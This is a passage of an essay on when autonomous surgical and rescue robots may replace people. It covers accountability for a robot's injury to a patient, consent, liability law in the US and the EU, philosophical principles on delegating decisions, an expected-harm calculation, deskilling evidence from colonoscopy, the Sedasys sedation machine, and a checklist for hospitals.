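| Dunn | Whether to operate, checking the anatomy, stopping the robot | Missing a sign that a competent supervisor would have caught |

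If none of them did anything of the kind, nobody is to blame. That can also happen without a robot. Some patients in Way and colleagues' study had suffered a terrible injury that was nobody's fault, because an illusion had misled a careful surgeon. A machine may widen this gap in accountability, since each party in the table can blame the other two.

Dunn is the most likely to be blamed unfairly. She was in the room, her name is on the chart, and a judge or reporter can understand her actions more easily than a training set. Yet she had only a few seconds to overrule a machine that was usually right, and both she and the machine were relying on the same misleading image. The law may require human oversight, but a supervisor who cannot realistically prevent an injury mainly serves to take the blame for it.

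### Who obtained consent, who explains and who pays

Before the operation, somebody had to ask Clarke for her consent. Sullins notes that surgeons have little time to win the trust of a patient they are about to operate on. Dunn would have had to tell Clarke that a machine would decide which tube to cut, how often it had injured patients like her, and how quickly a surgeon could take over. A robot could recite all this, perhaps more patiently, and might even notice that Clarke had not understood. But when Clarke asks "Would you have it done?", she is asking for advice from someone who could be in her position.

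Consent also has to cover unexpected findings during surgery. Sullins reports the dilemma of a surgeon who finds a dangerous tumour while operating for something else, when the patient is unconscious and has not agreed to its removal. A robot that matched good surgeons would sometimes stop here and call Dunn. The hospital might find these interruptions expensive and have every patient sign a form that lets the robot decide what to remove. This would prevent the interruptions but give Clarke less say over her own body. Sullins uses the term *reverse adaptation* for changes like this, in which people alter their norms to suit the limits of a technology when they could have demanded a better one.

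After the injury, Clarke needs to know what happened. She may be able to learn more than she would have after an operation by a human surgeon, whose notes contain little about an injury the surgeon did not notice. A robot can store every image it received and every movement it made, so a reviewer could find the frame in which it misidentified the duct and compare it with earlier cases. This record would show what the robot did but perhaps not why, because nobody can yet tell from a network's millions of settings why it mistook one tube for another.

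Someone also has to tell Clarke what went wrong. Sullins stresses that surgeons must put the patient's interests before their own and may not hide an error to avoid embarrassment or a lawsuit. A robot would have no motive to hide an error, but the company that stores its recordings does. A hospital that buys such a robot should therefore insist on holding a copy of the recordings. Otherwise, Clarke will have to rely for her explanation on the company, which has the most to lose from it. She may also want an apology. Dunn or the head of the hospital can give her one, but an apology from the robot would have no feeling behind it, like the affection of the automatic sweetheart.

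Compensation is the easiest part of accountability to settle without finding anyone at fault. New Zealand has a public scheme that compensates people for treatment injuries whether or not anyone was negligent, and in return patients mostly give up the right to sue for compensation. Makers of surgical robots could pay into a similar fund. If a robot injured four patients in a thousand and each injury cost $500,000, a levy of $2,000 on every operation would cover the claims. But a manufacturer might treat the levy as a running cost and stop looking for ways to prevent injuries. A levy that rose with the injury rate would help, as would a regulator able to withdraw the machine.

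Elsewhere Clarke would probably have to sue, and her chances would depend on where she lives and how the robot reached the market. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal law blocks many claims against the makers of devices that have gone through the FDA's full approval process. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a device that the FDA cleared because it resembled an older one. Most surgical robots have reached American hospitals this way. An autonomous robot would resemble nothing on the market and might well need full approval. The FDA would then have examined it more thoroughly, but Clarke could find it harder to win compensation from its manufacturer.

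The European Union has moved in the opposite direction. Its new directive on product liability, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A court may presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely and the case is so technical that proving it would be excessively difficult for her, so Clarke would not have to explain how a neural network confuses two ducts.

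So people can largely meet the accountability objection on the machine's behalf, through contracts, insurance and law, although it looked the hardest for a machine to meet. Better engineering would help them by providing clearer recordings and giving Dunn more time to intervene, but no improvement would make the robot answerable to Clarke. Engineering could remove the objection about care only to the extent that care matters for its effects, and experiments by Rubin and colleagues suggest that even some of those effects depend on the recipient believing that a person is there. To meet the objections about felt concern and moral motives, engineers would have to build a machine that feels and then convince Sparrow's medical officer that they had.

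## How to decide when a machine may replace a person

A hospital has to decide whether to let a robot operate before philosophers agree on whether a machine could care about a patient. Since the 1970s, computer scientists and philosophers have proposed several principles for such decisions. They disagree about whether good performance can ever be enough to justify replacing a person and, if it can, how much control people must keep.

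### Whether some decisions belong to people

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was startled by how quickly people confided in it. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not give computers certain tasks even if computers can do them. *The Limits of Computation* quotes his view that a computer might sometimes reach a correct legal or psychiatric decision, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) includes his remark that only humans should attempt some acts of thought, however intelligent machines become.

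When the AI researcher John McCarthy reviewed his book harshly, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated in *A Response to John McCarthy* that he saw no limit to how intelligent a computer could become. But he argued that its intelligence must stay alien to some human concerns, because a computer learns about the world differently from a person. He also feared that patients of a machine therapist would come to regard themselves as objects, and noted that a lobotomy, too, "cures" some disorders but harms the patient.

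He complained that many surgeons came to see everyone as something to cut and sew, though he accepted, like Sullins, that they need some detachment while they operate. His objection applies more strongly to the consultation, where a frail patient who talks only to a machine might start to think of herself as a list of risk factors.

The philosopher James Moor thought Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A visiting doctor may make better medical decisions than anyone in the community she visits, and a computer that never gets an infection may still be good at choosing antibiotics. *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) treats a computer's competence as an empirical question that neither enthusiasts nor critics can answer in advance.

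The evidence needed to justify replacing a person depends on the kind of decision. Where the standard is clear, as in betting on horses, the record matters most, and someone who keeps picking winners does not need to explain how. Where competent people disagree about the right answer, the reasons for each decision matter more. Moor's example was MYCIN, a program with more than 200 rules that recommended antibiotics and could explain which information it had used. Experts accepted its recommendations in 75 per cent of cases. A hospital should therefore judge a clipping robot mainly by the injuries it causes, but should also require reasons from a machine that advises for or against surgery. Reliable reasons are harder to get from a neural network than from MYCIN, because a network can produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with what determined its advice.

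Moor rejects three limits as general rules: that computers should never make decisions that people want to make, that people make better, or that people cannot override. The second fails where work is so dangerous or dull that sparing people from it justifies somewhat worse decisions. The same reasoning supports sending a mediocre robot into a gas-filled basement. He argues against the third by imagining computers that drive cars with far fewer deaths, and accident rates that rise sharply whenever passengers take over.

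Moor reserves one decision for people, the choice of basic goals and values and of the priorities among them. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects that people cannot keep this choice to themselves, because values are intertwined with the decisions computers make. For example, a surgical robot might be set to stop whenever it is less than 95 per cent sure which duct it has found, which makes operations longer in order to reduce injuries. Somebody has to choose between 95 and 99 per cent, and that is a choice about priorities, even if an engineer makes it while tuning the software.

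Johnson's objection does not rule out Moor's principle, but it makes the principle much harder to follow. A hospital has to find the settings that trade one good against another and choose them itself, rather than just write "patient safety" at the top of a policy and leave the rest to the manufacturer. In a network that learned from examples, some of these trade-offs may have no setting that anyone could find.

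### Yielding to a machine that is usually right

Kuflik (1999), in *Computers in control*, argues that people may defer to a greater expert, human or machine, but may not give up "background-oversight". They must check from time to time that the expert still does what they authorised, and be prepared to take the authority back. This is compatible with Moor's example of the cars, because passengers who cannot grab the wheel may still live in a city that can take the cars off the road. Likewise, a hospital could forbid surgeons to interrupt a robot between the first clip and the last, but still conduct a monthly review of the injuries it causes and withdraw it if they rise.

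In *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, Millar and Kerr consider a case in which a surgeon and a robot disagree and there is no time to find out why. They call a robot an expert if strong evidence shows that, on a well-defined set of tasks, its results are on average better than those of the average human expert. Doctors already accept that they should choose the treatment with the best evidence behind it, and Millar and Kerr argue that the same principle obliges them to yield to the robot. If robots are right in nine such disputes out of ten and people in seven, a surgeon who overrules the robot and saves the patient has had moral luck, because nothing she knew at the time indicated that the robot was wrong in this case.

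They admit that if the robot injures the patient, the hospital may be unable to explain the decision except by pointing to the robot's record. They also exclude plain malfunctions, when a person may obviously step in. But they assume that the surgeon cannot tell which cases the robot is bad at, and she often may be able to. We can calculate how accurate her suspicions must be to justify overriding the robot.

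### A rule for expected harm

Let *f* be the share of exceptional cases. Let h be the rate of harm in routine cases and H the rate in exceptional ones, with the letter p for the person and m for the machine. The person's overall rate of harm is (1 − f)h_p + fH_p, and the machine's is (1 − f)h_m + fH_m. The machine therefore does less harm when

(1 − f)(h_p − h_m) > f(H_m − H_p).

The left side is the harm the machine prevents in routine cases, and the right side is the harm it adds in exceptional ones.

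In an invented example, a surgeon harms 1 per cent of routine patients and 10 per cent of exceptional ones, while a robot harms 0.5 per cent of routine patients and 40 per cent of exceptional ones.

| Share of exceptional cases | Harm with the surgeon | Harm with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09% | 0.90% |
| 2% | 1.18% | 1.29% |
| 2%, with the robot handing over half of them safely | 1.18% | 0.99% |

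The robot does better than the surgeon when f is 1 per cent, but worse when f is 2 per cent. They do equally well when f is 0.5 / (0.5 + 30), or about 1.6 per cent. A hospital with younger, healthier patients might therefore be right to use the robot while another hospital should not, even though both have identical robots and equally good surgeons.

"Safely" in the last row means that patients the robot hands over do as well as if the surgeon had operated from the start. At 2 per cent, and on that assumption, the robot does less harm than the surgeon once it recognises and hands over a little more than 18 per cent of exceptional cases. Teaching a robot to notice some of its difficult cases may be easier than teaching it to handle them.

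A supervising surgeon can use the same break-even to decide when to overrule the robot. Suppose something about the tissue bothers her, and *q* is the chance that such a case is exceptional. Taking over raises the risk of harm by 0.5 percentage points if the case is routine and lowers it by 30 if it is exceptional, so she should take over whenever *q* is above 1.6 per cent. Her suspicions could be wrong 19 times out of 20 and still be worth acting on. Contrary to Millar and Kerr, she would not be relying on luck, because her doubt would carry information that the robot's average record does not.

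Millar and Kerr could fairly ask how a surgeon knows that her doubts are reliable. If she feels uneasy as often in routine cases as in exceptional ones, her unease doesn't help her tell them apart, and at a hospital where 1 per cent of cases are exceptional she should let the robot operate without intervening. The hospital can test this by having surgeons press a button whenever they have a doubt and later checking the patient's actual anatomy.

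H_m is the hardest number to obtain. By the zero-failure calculation, showing that the robot's injury rate in exceptional cases is below 10 per cent would take 29 such cases without an injury. At f = 1 per cent, it would take about 2,900 operations to encounter that many. Testers can reach that number sooner by seeking out exceptional cases, but only of kinds that somebody has thought of.

### When no surgeon or rescuer is available

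Now suppose the patient has an infected gallbladder and lives where nobody can operate, and that 15 per cent of such patients come to serious harm without surgery (again an invented figure). At f = 2 per cent, the robot's harm rate of 1.29 per cent was worse than the surgeon's, but it is far better than the rate without surgery. The robot would remain better than no surgery until about 37 per cent of cases were exceptional.

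This comparison supports using the robot less strongly than it seems to. In exceptional cases, the robot harms 40 per cent of patients and doing nothing harms 15 per cent, so the robot should still stop if it recognises such a case. But it has no surgeon to hand over to, and if it cuts the main bile duct, nobody nearby can repair the damage. There are also usually alternatives to doing nothing, since a nurse can give antibiotics and the patient may survive a long drive to a surgeon. The hospital should compare the robot with the best of these alternatives.

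At a collapsed building, human rescuers may reach some casualties too late. Suppose 30 per cent of the trapped casualties would die if a robot tried to free them and 10 per cent if a crew did, but engineers need two hours to make the building safe for the crew. If 15 per cent would die during those two hours, waiting for the crew would bring total deaths to 23.5 per cent, and the commander should wait. If 30 per cent would die during that time, the total would be 37 per cent, and the commander should send the robot. The two choices are equal when about 22 per cent would die during the wait. These figures leave out the danger to the crew, which would further favour the robot. A machine for chest compressions is likewise worth using during transport because the alternative to it is different there.

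A lack of available people can also result from a decision. A health ministry might install robots in rural hospitals that have no surgeons, then decide that it no longer needs to pay surgeons to work there. Ten years later, the robots would still be better than no surgery, but the hospitals would lack surgeons only because of the ministry's own policy. If the arrangement is meant to last, a fair comparison includes the surgeons, ambulances and training that the same money would have bought.

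### What the sum leaves out

The rule gives every harm equal weight, and on that basis the robot is the better choice at f = 1 per cent. At the same value of f, the surgeon is the better choice if an injury in an exceptional case is more than about 1.65 times as bad as one in a routine case. If the harm is usually an infected wound in routine cases and a severed bile duct in exceptional ones, the difference is surely greater than that.

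It also ignores who suffers the harm. Among 10,000 patients at f = 1 per cent, the surgeon would harm about 109 and the robot about 90. But among the hundred with exceptional anatomy, the surgeon would harm 10 and the robot 40. If nobody can tell beforehand who those hundred are, each patient has reason to choose the robot, because it is less likely to harm her. If a scan can identify them, the hospital should send them to a surgeon, and sending them to the robot to keep the average simple would be indefensible.

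Averages also don't show how mistakes cluster. A surgeon's bad habit injures only that surgeon's patients, while a faulty software update could introduce the same fault into every copy of a robot overnight. The manufacturer can correct the fault everywhere just as fast, provided that somebody notices it. Averages also leave out who is responsible for an injury, which is the question behind the responsibility gap, and any value that patients find in being treated by a person.

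Kuflik thinks that who brings about an outcome, and how, can matter as well as how good the outcome is. His examples are choosing a gift for a friend and solving a crossword, where having a computer do it defeats the purpose. Having a machine clip a duct doesn't defeat the purpose, but having one sit with someone trapped under a slab may, at least partly. So the rule works best as a test that a machine must pass before anyone considers the other reasons, and it comes closest to settling the question for tasks whose whole point is the result.

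### Why handing over is difficult

In the example, the robot did less harm than the surgeon at 2 per cent only because it handed over half the exceptional cases. The calculation assumed that she then did as well as if she had been operating all along. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and aircraft, explains why this is unlikely. Designers automate the work they understand and leave the operator the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. The operator must watch for failures, but people are poor at watching a process in which almost nothing happens. When something goes wrong, she has to use skills she no longer practises in a situation she has not been following closely. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

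Her argument can be included in the calculation. At f = 2 per cent, with half the exceptional cases handed over, the robot still does less harm if the surgeon who takes over harms up to 29 per cent of those patients, instead of 10. Above that rate, the hospital would have done better to leave the whole operation to the surgeon. A surgeon who arrives from the next room to find a bleeding artery and no clear view might well exceed that rate.

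False alarms make the surgeon's job harder. If the robot also hands over 5 per cent of routine cases by mistake, about five of every six calls will be unnecessary. The extra harm in those cases is tiny, but the surgeon learns to expect a false alarm even though one call in six is real. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* describes a further risk, called a "moral buffer", in which people who treat a system as a legitimate authority may distance themselves from what they do with it. Volunteers at Georgia Tech followed a lost robot through smoke, which suggests that people readily grant a machine that authority.

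Handover to a person works better if the machine can pause without making things worse. A gallbladder robot that stops before the first cut leaves the patient stable and gives the surgeon time to look. Once it has cut the artery, a pause may be dangerous. A rescue robot can wait beside a slab for hours, but not while holding it half lifted. Engineers can therefore put handover points before the irreversible steps and require the robot to be most certain there.

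All this assumes that the machine stays within the range its owners set. Testers should also check this by giving it cases outside that range and counting how often it proceeds anyway.

Supervisors tend to grow complacent, so *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* argues that, except in special circumstances, nobody should use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly better than people at them. In the example, that means ignoring the last row of the table. At f = 1 per cent, the unaided robot reduces harm by about 18 per cent, and the hospital would have to decide whether that is significant enough. This rule is a sensible default for a new machine, but it may be too strict where tests have shown that handover works.

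### Endoscopists after three months with AI

Bainbridge expected skills to fade when people stop using them. The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced software to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others. The study compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

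Before the doctors began using the software, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and became less motivated and less focused without it.

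The timing makes this uncertain. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 over about the same length of time, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, thinks the workload could explain the result (quoted in Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The second group of patients was also slightly younger, which lowers detection, but included more men, which raises it. The fall in detection remained after the team adjusted for age and sex.

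Another of the study's results gives more reason for doubt. On the days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, less than the 28.4 per cent they had found without it a few months earlier. Pooled trials had found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points. Either the software helped much less than usual in these centres, or the patients or the workload had changed in a way that would also have lowered detection on the days without AI. The doctors also did not find fewer advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, though these were too rare for the study to rule out a decline.

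The study is therefore a warning that AI may erode skill, but not proof. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss. In a letter about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors shift their attention to other parts of the work when a tool takes over one part, and that this does harm only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool fails or misleads. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and asked for rigorous trials.

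If the effect is real, it also distorts the comparison between person and machine. Budzyń and colleagues point out that doctors in the control groups of earlier trials may already have lost some skill through using AI on other patients, which would make the AI look better than it is. The same could happen with a surgical robot. As it took over more operations, surgeons would get less practice and become easier to outperform, so each new trial would seem to justify giving the robot more operations. A hospital can guard against this by recording how well its surgeons perform before the robot arrives.

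Surgeons' skills also matter for Kuflik's principle, because a hospital can withdraw a robot's authority only if it still has people who can do the work. Kuflik warns that people become more fallible if they rely on computers until they lose touch with the experience that went into programming them. To keep the power to take authority back, the hospital therefore has to pay every year for surgeons to do some operations by hand, even though the robot might do them slightly better.

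### Sedasys, a machine that handed over

Sedasys, a machine made by a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, gave patients the sedative propofol during colonoscopy. Propofol works fast, but a little too much can stop a patient's breathing, so in many American hospitals an anaesthetist or a specialised nurse gives it. The machine monitored the patient's oxygen and breathing, and prompted them through an earpiece to squeeze a handset. If the patient didn't respond or their oxygen fell, it reduced or stopped the drug and alerted the staff.

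In a trial of 1,000 patients, Pambianco and colleagues (2011) compared sedation with the machine to the usual method in that trial, an older combination of drugs given by the endoscopist's own team. They found adverse events in 5.8 per cent of patients sedated with the machine and 8.7 per cent of the others. Newspapers expected the machine to replace anaesthetists giving propofol, but the trial did not compare it with them.

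The FDA refused to approve Sedasys in 2010, then approved it in 2013 with conditions. Staff could use it only on adults who were healthy or mildly ill, for colonoscopy or a similar examination of the stomach, and an anaesthesia professional had to be immediately available. The limits on patients and procedures kept f in the harm rule low, and having a professional available provided for handover.

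Johnson & Johnson stopped selling the machine in 2016 because few hospitals bought it. Anaesthetists had campaigned against it, and it could provide only light to moderate sedation, while many patients and endoscopists had grown used to deeper sedation. Having a professional on call also reduced the savings. The withdrawal is therefore not evidence that the machine was dangerous or that handover failed, but it illustrates a difficulty with using expert backup to make a limited machine safe. If the experts must stay close enough to help, the hospital still has to pay them and may prefer to let them do the job.

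### What the law requires in October 2026

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Depending on the system's risk and autonomy, overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

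These duties do not yet apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). Systems that the Act lists by use, including software for triaging emergency patients, must comply from 2 December 2027. AI in products that already need safety certification, such as surgical robots, must comply from 2 August 2028. AIhub counts the delay and the withdrawal of a proposed directive on AI liability as part of a regulatory retreat. Until August 2028, a surgical robot in Europe needs certification under the medical device rules, which require the manufacturer to control risks but contain no equivalent of Article 14. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through those rules, which could change the requirements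 that eventually apply.

The United States has no general law of this kind. The FDA reviews each device for its intended use and can make supervision a condition of approval, as it did with Sedasys. Since 2 February 2026, manufacturers have had to follow quality rules based on an international standard. These cover how a company designs and monitors its devices, but do not require a person to watch each operation. Hospitals that treat Medicare patients must define which practitioners may perform which surgery, according to their competence. These rules assume that the surgeon is human and do not state what the supervisor of an autonomous one must be able to do. For rescue drones, the ordinary federal aviation rules are more specific. They make a certified pilot responsible for each flight and forbid anyone to fly several drones at once without a waiver.

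Even the European duties would not guarantee that a supervisor catches errors. Dunn, who watched a robot cut Clarke's bile duct, could have had a stop button, the right training and full authority, and still have seen nothing wrong in the image. A hospital that wants oversight to prevent injuries has to test whether its supervisors catch errors, but the law does not clearly require such tests.

### Questions to answer before substitution

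A hospital or rescue service considering such a machine could ask the manufacturer and itself these questions, and get the answers in writing.

1. Which tasks and decisions will the machine take over, and who will do the rest? "Gallbladder surgery" is too vague an answer. "Clipping and cutting after a surgeon has confirmed both tubes" is precise enough to test.
2. What would happen to these patients or casualties without the machine? The answer should name the help they would really get, and how long it would take to arrive.
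3. How common are exceptional cases here, and how does the machine perform in them? A manufacturer that has tested only ordinary cases cannot answer the second half, and the service should not accept an overall average instead.
4. Who chose the settings that trade one harm against another? If the manufacturer did, the service should ask to see them and have its own clinicians or commanders decide.
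5. Can the person who takes over do so in time? Staff should rehearse with faults that they do not expect, and the service should count how many they catch.
6. How will people keep the skills they need when the machine fails? Someone has to schedule the practice, pay for it, and measure performance without the machine.
7. What will patients be told, and can they choose a person? Unconscious casualties cannot choose, so a rescue service should settle its policy in public before the disaster.
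8. Who will investigate an injury, explain it and pay for it? The service should hold its own copy of the machine's recordings and know whose insurance applies.
9. What result would make the service stop using the machine, and who has the authority to stop it? The service should fix the figure before the first operation and repeat the tests after every software update. It should also know who would do the work the next morning.
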